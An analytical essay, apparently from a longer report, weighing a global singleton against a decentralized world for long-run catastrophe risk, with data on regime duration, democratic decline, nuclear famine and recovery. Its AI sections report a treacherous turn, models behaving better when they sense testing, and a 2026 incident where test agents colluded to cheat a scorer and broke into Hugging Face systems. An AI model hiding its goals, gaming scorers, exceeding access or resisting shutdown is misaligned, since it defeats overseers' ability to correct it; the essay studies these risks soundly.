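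Finnveden and colleagues have a partial answer. An institution made of software could restore its members to an earlier state and test thousands of copies of them, which cities and nations can't do with their citizens. This works best against random drift, because the majority would outvote a few copies that drifted in different directions. It is weaker against a flaw in the original design, because every copy would share it. If they all misread the same clause, for example, a vote wouldn't correct the error. Testing might reveal the flaw, but only if a tester knew the right answer.

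If a tyranny's machines all drifted in the same way, the regime could become kinder, but it could just as easily become worse, so shared flaws do not necessarily help its subjects. Their hope is that the machines would disagree among themselves, since some might then side with the population. The resets and votes would remove this kind of disagreement.

Stopping all learning would protect the regime's values, but the regime could then never leave Earth, which the ageing sun will make uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years. It might also be unprepared for some danger it had never thought about. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security, because one successful hack could do more damage in a centralized world than in a divided one.

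### Competitors on Earth and beyond it

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky calls his earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his reasoning. He thinks technology could largely remove several causes of change: ageing and death, the turnover of generations, governments' limited control over what happens in their territory, and natural disasters. He is less sure about competition between societies, since rival governments with advanced technology could still attack each other.

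This doubt applies mainly to lock-in in a decentralized world. A singleton has no rival societies, so it already lacks the cause of change that Karnofsky considers hardest to remove. He also describes a ratchet, in which a society that stays open to change could give up its openness in any year, while one that chooses permanence may need to choose only once. Hanson is sceptical about immortal machines but partly agrees. He thinks central bodies strong enough to limit competition between values could freeze those values, even if people had created them to allow more time for reflection.

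Competition might still come from outside. Hanson expects whoever dominates Earth to meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word. Finnveden and colleagues also expect first contact to be billions of years away, and say the result would depend on whether attack or defense is easier across space. Aliens could perhaps end a tyranny that nobody on Earth could. But a billion years is about as long as Earth can continue to support complex life, and we have no reason to assume the aliens would care about the tyrant's subjects.

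### From a yearly chance of escape to an expected duration

If a regime has the same chance h of ending in every year, its expected duration is 1/h years. The chance that it is still in power after t years is

(1 − h)^t

The table compares four values of h. The last column shows where each value might come from.

| Yearly chance of escape | Expected duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Source of the value |
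|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | About 1 in 23,000 | Autocracies over the past two centuries |
| 0.14% | About 720 years | 25% | The highest value consistent with Caplan's guesses |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% | The yearly risk in Hanson's example of collective suicide |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.9% | Ord's estimate of natural existential risk |

The value for autocracies comes from *Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach*, which estimates how often countries have moved from one type of regime to another. Autocracies have a median lifetime of 69 years, which is what a constant 1 percent chance of ending each year would produce. This estimate is very rough, with a margin of error of 62 years either way. Full democracies have a median lifetime of 244 years, with an even larger margin of error. All these countries had neighbours and a singleton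 would have none, which is a reason to expect a lower chance of escape under a singleton.

Nobody knows h for a world regime, and averaging its possible values underestimates how long the regime should be expected to last. Suppose h is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.0001 percent. The average is about 0.5 percent, which would give an expected duration of 200 years. The correct expectation is the average of 100 years and 1 million years, or about 500,000 years. If the regime were still in power after 500 years, the chance that it had the lower h would have risen from one-half to more than 99 percent.

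The yearly chance of the regime falling could also change as it aged. If the chance rose steadily from 0.2 percent to 1 percent over two centuries and then stayed there, roughly the pattern Scheffer and colleagues found, the regime's expected duration would be about 160 years, compared with 500 years at a constant 0.2 percent. In MacAskill's escape velocity, the risk instead falls with age. Suppose a regime has a 10 percent chance of falling in its first 10 years, 5 percent in the next 20, and 2.5 percent in the next 40, with the risk continuing to halve each time the period doubles. The chance that it never falls is about 81 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent in each period, the regime would almost certainly fall someday, but it would still have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. The dispute between Hanson and MacAskill is therefore largely about whether a regime becomes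 easier or harder to remove as it ages.

The harm done by a temporary tyranny also depends on how long the future could be. Suppose Earth could support a good civilization for a billion years, and a permanent tyranny would have a loss of 1.5. On the totalling view, the same tyranny would have a loss of only 0.000015 if it ended after 10,000 years, or 0.0015 if it ended after a million, provided that a full recovery followed. Most of the expected loss therefore comes from regimes that never end, or that end too late or too badly for anyone to recover. On the view that only miserable future lives count, however, ten generations of slight misery could be as bad as extinction.

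### When the regime falls and nothing recovers

Recovery can fail because the regime never falls or because it falls too late. The chance of recovery, r, is therefore the chance that the regime ends while a good future is still possible, multiplied by the chance that people then manage to build one. Suppose one regime is certain to fall but leaves only a 30 percent chance of a good future afterward, while another has a 50 percent chance of falling but would leave an 80 percent chance. Then r is 0.3 for the first and 0.4 for the second. If the loss is 1.5, a regime is worse than extinction when r is below one in three, so only the regime that is certain to fall is worse than extinction.

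Defeated rulers might use their weapons on everyone else, or the population might no longer know how to run a society without its rulers. MacAskill's designed subjects, who sincerely want the dictator's rule, might restore it if his machines broke down.

Space settlement could make the fall of the central government almost irrelevant. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the regime's values and keep following them without further contact. If star systems are also much easier to defend than to attack, as MacAskill thinks possible, a revolution on Earth would free only Earth.

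A lasting regime would also keep out any successors humanity might otherwise have. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would someday settle this part of space at around 50 percent. Together, these estimates give roughly a 75 percent chance that somebody would replace us. If the replacements were on average as good as humanity would have been, extinction would destroy only a quarter of the value of a good future. A worthless regime that held the same territory forever would destroy all of it. If the loss from extinction is set at 1, the loss from that regime would be 4, even if nobody in it suffered.

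## Judging whether failure would be sudden or give warning

A singleton that could last forever is less dangerous if people can see it going wrong and stop it in time. The warning window is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the point after which nobody can correct it. A warning helps only if this window is longer than the time people need to respond and somebody who wants to respond still has the power to.

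A warning helps only if people notice it, agree on what it means and act in time. Suppose a slow failure gives 12 years of warning, and noticing takes 4 years, agreeing 3 and acting 2. The response takes 9 years, which leaves 3 to spare. If agreeing took 7 years, the response would take 13 and finish a year too late, even with the same warning.

In the worked example, a singleton has a 5 percent chance of failing, with a loss of 1.5 if the failure is permanent and 0.02 if people correct it. Suppose sudden failures have no warning window, and in four out of five slow failures somebody still has the power to act.

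| Singleton's failures | Response time | Share corrected | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sudden | Any | 0 | 0.075 |
| 60% slow, 40% sudden | 9 years | 48% | 0.039 |
| All slow | 9 years | 80% | 0.016 |
| All slow | 13 years | 0 | 0.075 |

The decentralized world's expected loss is about 0.024. With these figures, the singleton is the lesser risk only if more than about 87 percent of its failures are slow and people respond within the 12-year window.

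### The case for sudden failure

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical world in which driverless trucks and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a much more general system and test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It passes every test, so they let it out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn": an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to get away with it.

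An AI whose goals differ from its makers' has a reason to hide them for as long as its makers can shut it down. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a level of capability past which an AI can resist being shut down or changed. A useful warning would have to come before the AI reaches that level, and an AI that understood this would try to give none until then.

But the turn doesn't require lying. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. An inspector who had examined it a year earlier would have found no hidden plan, because none existed yet.

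More testing doesn't help detect an unsafe system that can pass any test. Suppose that before testing, a system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, a 20 percent chance of being openly faulty and a 10 percent chance of being unsafe but able to pass any test. Passing good tests would rule out open faults and raise the chance that the system is safe to 87.5 percent (0.7/0.8). A thousand more tests of the same kind would not change that. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to read the system's goals from its internal workings, could raise it further.

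One can reply that hiding its goals would be difficult for an AI, and that it would probably try before it could do so well, so people might catch the attempt. This is plausible if capabilities grow slowly, but less so if a system goes from clumsy to expert within weeks.

Once the founders of a protective singleton have handed over power to it, a warning helps only if the singleton accepts correction or still depends on people who can refuse to obey.

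A failure can also be sudden because the part that fails has never been tested. Suppose each state has a disputed succession about once a century, and every state has the same flaw in its rules for settling such disputes. In a world of 50 states, the flaw causes a crisis somewhere every two years on average, and the other 49 can then change their rules. A world government with the same flaw would have its first crisis after a century on average, and that crisis would affect everyone. It could hold drills, but they would reveal only the faults that somebody thought to look for.

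### The case for gradual failure

A world government run by people would probably go wrong more slowly. Someone who wanted to capture it would have to replace judges, commanders and officials, and others might notice. Its mission could also expand gradually. A sensor network installed to detect engineered diseases might later be used to find smugglers, and then people who organize protests against the network. Its values could drift too, as each generation of officials taught the next a slightly different idea of what protection means.

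Totalitarian regimes have developed at different speeds. Caplan notes that the Soviet Union became totalitarian very quickly, because Lenin began remaking society as soon as he had power. In Germany the change was gradual, and the Nazi state tried to control nearly every area of life only in the last years of the war.

The best evidence on timing comes from democracies whose own elected leaders dismantled them. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg research institute that scores how democratic countries are, counted 99 episodes between 1900 and 2023 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. According to its January 2025 policy brief, about 80 percent of such episodes ended with the country becoming an autocracy. But in 46 percent of the episodes, the country became an autocracy and then returned to democracy.

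These recoveries were quick. On average, people halted the decline about 4 years after it began and reversed it after about 6. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. This suggests a warning period of roughly a decade, though some of the countries that never recovered may have had weaker oppositions from the start.

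Hungary may become an exception. Viktor Orbán came to power in 2010, and V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* classes the country from 2018 onward as an electoral autocracy, which holds elections but does not meet the standards of a democracy. Voters removed him in April 2026, after 16 years. Than and Komuves (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Hungary's conservative icon Orban defeated by centre-right opposition*, that the winning party was set to have more than the two-thirds majority it needed to undo his constitutional changes. Whether it will restore democracy is still open. De Kergolay, in *Hungary After Orbán*, thinks the test is whether the new government builds a system that no leader can capture again.

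Hungary also faced pressure from outside. The European Union had suspended funds over concerns about Hungarian democracy, and voters had grown tired of isolation and a stagnant economy. A captured world government would face no such outside pressure. However, V-Dem finds that outside pressure helps only where democratic forces at home are strong, and a singleton could also have independent courts and broad opposition coalitions.

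Recovery may not last even when it comes in time. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about four in five kept the democracy they had regained for at least five years. Since then only Mali and Malawi have done so, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year. This is partly because the old ruler's appointees stay in the courts and agencies, and because new leaders tend to like the extra powers they inherit. If the same would happen after a singleton's failure, the loss of 0.02 for a corrected failure is too low.

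A gradual decline may take less than a decade. V-Dem's 2026 report records a decline in the United States in 2025 alone that was as deep as democracies in the current wave have typically undergone over about ten years. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year drop. Five of those drops came from military coups, and the sixth came when the sitting leader seized extra powers.

### Seeing the danger and agreeing on it

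Slow failures can be hard to detect because each step is small. V-Dem dates Cambodia's latest decline from 2015 but first listed it in 2025, after ten years of marginal changes had added up to a substantial one. V-Dem deliberately sets a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but its specialists still took about as long to confirm this decline as a typical democracy has to reverse one.

When people do see the steps, they may disagree about what the steps mean. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, call this "regime uncertainty". In 2010 the Turkish government held a referendum on 26 constitutional amendments, which voters had to accept or reject as a single package. Most strengthened civil liberties and social rights, but several made it easier to fill the courts with government loyalists. Many supporters of democracy weighed the amendments one by one and voted yes. Others looked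 at the government's earlier behaviour and saw an attempt to take over the judiciary.

This could be a serious problem under a protective singleton, which would often have a good reason to want more power. If it asked to inspect every private laboratory after a narrowly avoided epidemic, a sensible person might agree. The same person might agree to the next ten requests, each of them reasonable, and then find that nobody could refuse another.

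Raising the alarm early can also do harm. In Venezuela, opponents of Hugo Chávez tried to remove him with a military coup and a general strike in 2002 and 2003, and they boycotted the legislative elections of 2005. Somer and McCoy argue that these changes of strategy confused voters and helped Chávez's party take complete control of the legislature and the supreme court. The opposition united and won a legislative election in 2015, about a decade and a half after the decline began. The threat was obvious by then, which made it easier to unite, but Chávez and his successor had had all that time to entrench themselves.

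Somer and McCoy find that of 25 countries where democracy has gradually declined since 1990, only four have regained their original level, and only Sri Lanka has kept it for more than five years. This is far below V-Dem's 46 percent, partly because their criteria are stricter and many of their cases are unfinished. For example, they counted Hungary as still declining a few days before Orbán lost. But they also exclude coups, while V-Dem includes recoveries from coups and wartime occupation. A coup at least makes it obvious that something has gone wrong, so slow failures may not be easier to reverse than sudden ones.

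### Rulers who don't hear bad news

A government that has become oppressive may also stop noticing its own mistakes. Caplan observes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, because warning of a coming disaster sounds like dissent, which in turn sounds like disloyalty. He cites Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade the Soviet Union in June 1941.

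The Stalin example fits only part of Caplan's explanation, because if Stalin ignored the evidence, somebody had reported it. The example better supports Caplan's other point, that one man's quirks can decide the fate of millions when power is concentrated. China's Great Leap famine is a clearer case of people hiding bad news, since local officials reported harvests that did not exist.

Caplan cautions that totalitarian governments can still be very effective against a danger they take seriously. Stalin got nuclear weapons very quickly by putting them ahead of everything else in the economy. Although such governments are slow to notice problems, their ability to act quickly once they do would help against a threat like an asteroid. It wouldn't help if the government itself were the problem.

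A singleton run by AI might avoid this blindness, since an AI need not fear prison, but that would depend on how people had trained it. If they had rewarded it for reports that pleased them, it might learn to leave out the same facts that a frightened official would. No foreign newspaper or intelligence service would exist to reveal them.

### What AI systems have shown so far

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and were less likely to break rules covertly when they did. This makes good test results less reassuring. But the researchers could see it happening, partly because the models wrote out their reasoning.

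A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on the tests, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people.

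OpenAI had a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know that the board existed or how significant the agents' messages were. Staff blocked the route they had found, and the tests resumed. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own. That was at least seven weeks after the first sign, while the agents had needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computer clusters.

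According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face one, across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log them and let independent researchers examine the worst.

These incidents are evidence against the idea that a misbehaving AI will always behave perfectly until it can win. Systems that are not yet very powerful show signs of trouble, which is a good reason to watch them closely before giving them authority. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a more capable system would also reveal itself. Bostrom's argument concerns an AI that understands its position well enough to wait, and an AI that had already hidden its goals successfully would not appear in any record of incidents.

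They also give little evidence of how much warning would help if nobody could pause the guardian. OpenAI found out late, but it could still revoke the agents' access and stop the tests. With such a guardian, people might make the same discovery and be unable to act on it. The first public report also came from another company, and a singleton has no outside equal that could make one.

### Signs to watch for

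Most signs that would convince everyone, such as a guardian refusing an order, come too late to be of use. To act in time, people would have to rely on ambiguous signs, some of which will be false alarms.

A false alarm can do little harm compared with a permanent failure. Suppose people could pause a guardian for a year, during which the world would face the risks of the decentralized world in the worked example. The expected loss there was about 0.024 over a century, or 0.00024 for one year. A permanent failure has a loss of 1.5, so the pause is worthwhile if its chance of preventing one is more than 0.00024/1.5, or about 1 in 6,000. The calculation assumes that the pause doesn't itself start a war, that people keep taking alarms seriously after several false ones, and that they can still pause the guardian.

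| Sign | Why it matters | Would it come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI guardian behaves better when it recognizes a test | Good test results may not predict what it will do with power | Yes, if people see it before the handover |
| It cheats on tasks or contacts systems it has no permission to use | It may ignore other limits too | Yes, if the news reaches somebody who can stop it |
| The authorities put pressure on journalists and independent groups | V-Dem finds that autocratizing leaders typically attack these first and most | Usually, with years to spare in past democracies |
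| Popular reforms come bundled with new powers over the courts | Loyalists could later block any correction | Yes, but people will disagree about what it means |
| Emergency powers outlast the emergency or serve new purposes | The guardian's mission is creeping | Usually, if people still control its budget or mandate |
| Officials report only good news | They may be afraid to report anything else | Perhaps, but people outside the government may learn of it late |
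| Machines that obey a few people replace soldiers, police and officials | Fewer people can stop an abuse by refusing to take part | Only until the replacement is nearly complete |
| The guardian refuses an order to stop or disables the means of stopping it | It no longer accepts correction | Too late, unless people have another way to stop it |
| Mass repression begins, or elections can no longer remove the rulers | The rulers no longer need consent | Probably too late under a singleton, although some countries have recovered |

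## Judging how far decentralized catastrophes are partial and recoverable

Neighbours can help a country recover from a bad government, but only if they are spared the catastrophe themselves. The case against a protective singleton therefore assumes that most catastrophes in a decentralized world spare some societies or leave survivors who can rebuild. The result of the worked example depends heavily on the unrecoverable share, the fraction of catastrophes with no recovery. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, a recovered civilization need not have today's institutions or technologies.

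### How division limits damage

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population, according to the review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Nearby American Samoa, under a different government, quarantined ships and had no deaths. A single authority over both might have closed both harbours or left both open.

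Distance gives people time to learn of a danger before it arrives, and some dangers never reach them. Separate societies also tend to keep spare copies of knowledge and institutions. Western Europe lost many works of Greek science after the fall of Rome and got them back centuries later from Byzantine and Arabic copies.

A singleton could also spread people out and keep libraries and seed banks on every continent, but its own mistakes would still affect everyone, as disasters imposed by central governments have shown on a smaller scale.

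### Three layers of defence

For a catastrophe to cause human extinction, it has to start, spread and then finish off the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe a layer of defence at each stage. Prevention stops catastrophes from starting, response stops them from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to rebuild after a global catastrophe. The chance that a danger causes extinction within some period is

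p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Extinction can come slowly, for example if civilization never recovers and a later disaster kills everyone.

Suppose c is 0.5, g is 0.4 and e is 0.05. The chance of a global catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, the same as the decentralized world's chance of failure in the worked example, and the chance of extinction is 0.01. Halving c, g or e would halve the chance of extinction. Because e is much smaller than c, lowering e by 0.025 would cut the chance of extinction in half, while lowering c by 0.1 would cut it by a fifth.

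Division generally weakens prevention, since wars and the overuse of shared resources both involve a failure to coordinate. It can help or hurt the response. A country can close its borders without waiting for permission, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that mistrust makes a joint response harder. They also think small causes most often have huge effects in systems designed to concentrate power, such as a nuclear chain of command. A singleton would be such a system, but a world of nuclear states contains several.

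Division helps most with resilience. Some people are out of contact for months at a time or have several years of stored food, so a catastrophe would be very unlikely to reach everybody by chance. It could reach everybody if it were everywhere at once, like a poison in the atmosphere, or if it were a disease that people carried with them before they knew they were infected. Division also gives much less protection against an enemy who hunts down survivors.

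A world authority that halved c but doubled e would prevent half of all catastrophes, which is a great benefit to the people alive at the time, but it would leave the chance of extinction at 0.01 (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.10).

Multiplying the averages for each layer can understate the risk of extinction, because a danger that defeats one layer may also be good at defeating the next. Suppose two dangers are equally likely to start, one with g = 0.1 and e = 0.01, and the other with g = 0.7 and e = 0.19. Multiplying the averages gives 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, but the true average chance of extinction once a catastrophe has started is 0.067. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues did not model how the layers affect one another, though they mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

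### Past catastrophes

All the figures in this table are approximate, especially for the earlier cases.

| Catastrophe | Share killed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1347–1351 | A third to a half of Europeans | Europe's population took 150 to 200 years to recover, but most states and universities carried on |
| Depopulation of the Americas after 1492 | About 90 percent of the indigenous population | The continents' total population took about 350 years to recover, mostly through settlers and enslaved Africans |
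| First World War | About 1 percent of the world | European output regained its prewar level in about seven years |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 1 to 5 percent of the world | World population growth soon resumed |
| Second World War | About 3 percent of the world, but about a sixth of Poland's people | Western European output recovered in about five years; Poland's population took more than thirty |

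The Black Death is an encouraging precedent for recovery because most institutions survived it even though so many people died. It also left fields, buildings and tools intact, and in England the surviving labourers could demand higher wages. Unlike the plague, a nuclear war would also destroy much of this property and many institutions.

The Americas are a much less reassuring example. Koch and colleagues, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, estimate that 90 percent of the Indigenous population died. Humanity recovered, but the Aztec and Inca states never did, and most of the later population growth was among newcomers and their descendants. The loss was partial only for the species as a whole. The catastrophe also happened because separate societies came into contact, and conquest and forced labour made recovery harder for the survivors. Survivors of a global catastrophe would face no outside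 conqueror, but they would also have no untouched continent from which to repopulate the rest.

The five recoveries in the table do not show that humanity always recovers. Even if the cases were independent trials, and 45 percent of such catastrophes were unrecoverable, five in a row would all be recoverable about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵). Most of the cases are also too small to count as trials, since perhaps only the Black Death came close to Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population.

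Observer selection weakens the evidence further, because nobody would be here to record a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Suppose the share of catastrophes that are unrecoverable is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent. The chance of surviving five catastrophes is about 95 percent if the share is 1 percent and 17 percent if it is 30 percent, so our survival would ordinarily raise the probability of the lower figure from 50 to 85 percent. Someone who thinks we should take our own existence as given would leave it at 50 percent, because every observer finds that their species has survived.

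Philosophers disagree about which of these is right, but the problem affects only catastrophes that would have left no observers. People elsewhere can record the complete collapse of one region, so regional cases remain good evidence about regional recovery. Observer selection also can't explain why the recorded disasters did so little damage to the species, because a world that had shrunk to a million people and grown back would also contain observers, who would find traces of the decline.

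ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. They also cite risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that our ancestors did not depend on the fragile systems that modern civilization needs.

### Deaths and survivors in a nuclear war

Soot from cities burned in a nuclear war could rise into the stratosphere, where rain does not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. In most models, more people die from the resulting famine than from the bombs. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) simulated the effects on farming and fishing and estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia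 more than 5 billion.

Xia and colleagues considered six nuclear war scenarios, which put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In the smallest, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to IFLScience, the explosions would kill 27 million people, and hunger would kill another 255 million within two years, mostly in countries that had not fought. Political independence would do little to protect those countries, because they share an atmosphere with the ones that fought.

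The harm would still be uneven. IFLScience reports that after the largest war, Australia, New Zealand and parts of South America might still be able to feed themselves. Australians get about half their calories from wheat, and Scimex's *Even a small nuclear war could lead to famine* reports that the models predict smaller losses for Australian wheat. If 5 billion people died, it would be by far the worst disaster in history, but up to about 3 billion of today's population would survive, which is more people than were alive in 1950.

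These estimates could be too high or too low. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast them with work by Reisner and colleagues, who expect the fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Ross (2025) subtitled his *Arms Control Today* article on the question "Scientists Are Divided".

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own but proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, while about half is more likely. Correcting these assumptions should lower some older estimates. But nobody knows well how much of a modern city would burn or how high the smoke would rise, and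 the uncertainty grows at each step from the explosion to the effect on harvests.

More recent work hasn't narrowed the range much. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites projections that between 0.26 and 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war. It also estimates that skin cancer caused by damage to the ozone layer would kill more than 75,000 people in some cases, very few compared with the famine. The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon is more pessimistic about the worst case. In the abstract of his *Drell Lecture 2026* at Stanford's CISAC, he suggests that environmental damage and social breakdown together might kill almost everyone on Earth, though he calls such deaths difficult to predict.

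People might also produce food without farming. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a sudden, permanent end to all agriculture. The United States could then feed its population on edible microbes and synthetic food, using about 16 percent of its annual natural gas production, 6 percent of its electricity and $530 billion worth of new factories. Some countries might manage this before their stored food ran out, but perhaps not if the disaster came when stocks were low. The calculation is more relevant to a crop plague than to a nuclear war, which could destroy the gas pipelines and factories along with the harvest.

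### Countries that depend on one another

The trade that makes countries rich could also make them fail together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *White Paper* on cascading disasters describes food, water, energy and financial systems that are built for efficiency and tightly linked. Even a limited nuclear exchange could cause failures far from any explosion, when governments were least able to cope. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who warns that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if their food and power supplies stopped.

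In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, shares this worry but takes a more cheerful view of past collapses. He calls large societies built on domination "Goliaths" and argues that ordinary people were often better off after one collapsed, because they no longer had to support its rulers and many were farmers who already knew how to feed themselves. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse, because most people in rich countries depend on specialized systems, the whole world is connected, and rulers have nuclear weapons.

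This is a strong reason not to rely on the reassuring historical cases. But a collapse that reaches every country need not be equally severe in all of them. Luisa Rodriguez estimates in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* that between 1 and 2 billion people may still depend on subsistence farming. They would suffer from the loss of medicine and some farm supplies, but many could still grow food. Connections can also help with recovery. The National Academies committee notes that they could give outsiders a way to intervene as well as spread the harm.

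### Whether the survivors could die out

Rodriguez considers whether a collapse would lead to extinction within about a generation. She describes three cases:

- Half the population dies, with no major damage to infrastructure or the climate. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely.
- Ninety percent die, and survivors face ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She thinks extinction is very unlikely.
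- All but 0.01 percent die, which leaves about 800,000 people in similar conditions. She thinks extinction is fairly unlikely.

The survivors would begin with the food, tools, fuel and books that everyone else had left behind. Rodriguez calls the time these supplies would last a "grace period" and guesses that it might run from one year to more than ten, depending on how many people fought over them. During this time, people who had never farmed could learn how from books in libraries. Ignorance can kill, as it did on the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 men had no survival manual for the Arctic and starved there, while the Inuit lived well.

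In the second case, temperatures might fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere, so farming could continue in some places. She scales down an older study of a much larger war to estimate that lethal fallout would cover up to 7.5 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Billions of people could still live on that land, because people live so close together.

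Her main argument is that humanity survives if at least one group does. If each of n groups independently has a chance q of dying out, the chance that all die out is qⁿ. The following table shows her results for 8 million survivors when each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | Practically zero |
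| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45 percent |
| 1 million | 8 | 92 percent |

Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 or a million people would have a 99 percent chance of dying out, though the last two figures look alarming. A population of between 100 and 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even before counting damage to the climate.

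The calculation depends heavily on the groups' chances of survival being independent, as she says. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as a disease that keeps returning, kills every group. The chance of extinction is then at least 5 percent, whether there are eight groups or eight thousand. Scattered survivors would be safer from local droughts and wars but not from a danger that was everywhere.

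Her evidence is also thin. She says she spent only two to three hours on whether farming could continue in the second case, and she calls her calculation of supplies very rough. Several experts she spoke to agreed with her, but 80,000 Hours notes that no university has a department for this subject and that governments have little reason to plan for it.

### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Rodriguez leaves out endless stagnation, unrecoverable dystopias and second catastrophes, so her estimates don't measure the share of catastrophes that would be unrecoverable. Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) considers recovery as well as extinction. Recovery and extinction need separate estimates because people could survive for a hundred thousand years and never build another city. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the chance of such a permanent loss an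 open question.

Population size alone would not take very long to recover. At a growth rate of 0.1 percent a year, 80 million people would become 8 billion in about 4,600 years, and 800,000 would do so in about 9,200. These periods are long in human history but very short compared with the billion years that Earth may remain habitable.

Industry may be harder to rebuild than population. Britain industrialized with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to get. Survivors of a catastrophe might therefore have too little fuel to make the machines needed to reach the rest.

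However, large coal deposits still lie close to the surface in places such as Wyoming, and Brazil makes some of its iron with charcoal. Ruined cities would contain huge amounts of refined metal. Extracting aluminium from ore takes a lot of electricity, but a charcoal fire can melt aluminium scrap. Survivors would also know that electricity and vaccines were possible, which nobody knew in 1700.

Whether the shortage matters depends on whether it would delay reindustrialization or prevent it. If survivors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of industrializing in any given year, they would almost certainly succeed within 100,000 years, but they would never succeed if they needed a resource that was gone. Delay seems more likely, since charcoal, water power and scrap would remain, though no society has industrialized without fossil fuels. Continued mining also worsens the shortage, so a collapse two centuries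 from now could be harder to recover from than one today.

The new civilization might have worse values than ours. A period of hunger and violence could favour groups that enslaved their neighbours, and people might keep those habits after the food returned. The National Academies committee mentions that governments might curtail civil liberties after a nuclear war. But the survivors' values could also be better, and our civilization isn't guaranteed a good future either. After a nuclear winter, the places most likely to keep working governments include Australia and New Zealand, both stable democracies. Worse values would make a collapse unrecoverable only if they lasted, and in a rebuilt world of many societies, each would still be subject to correction by the others.

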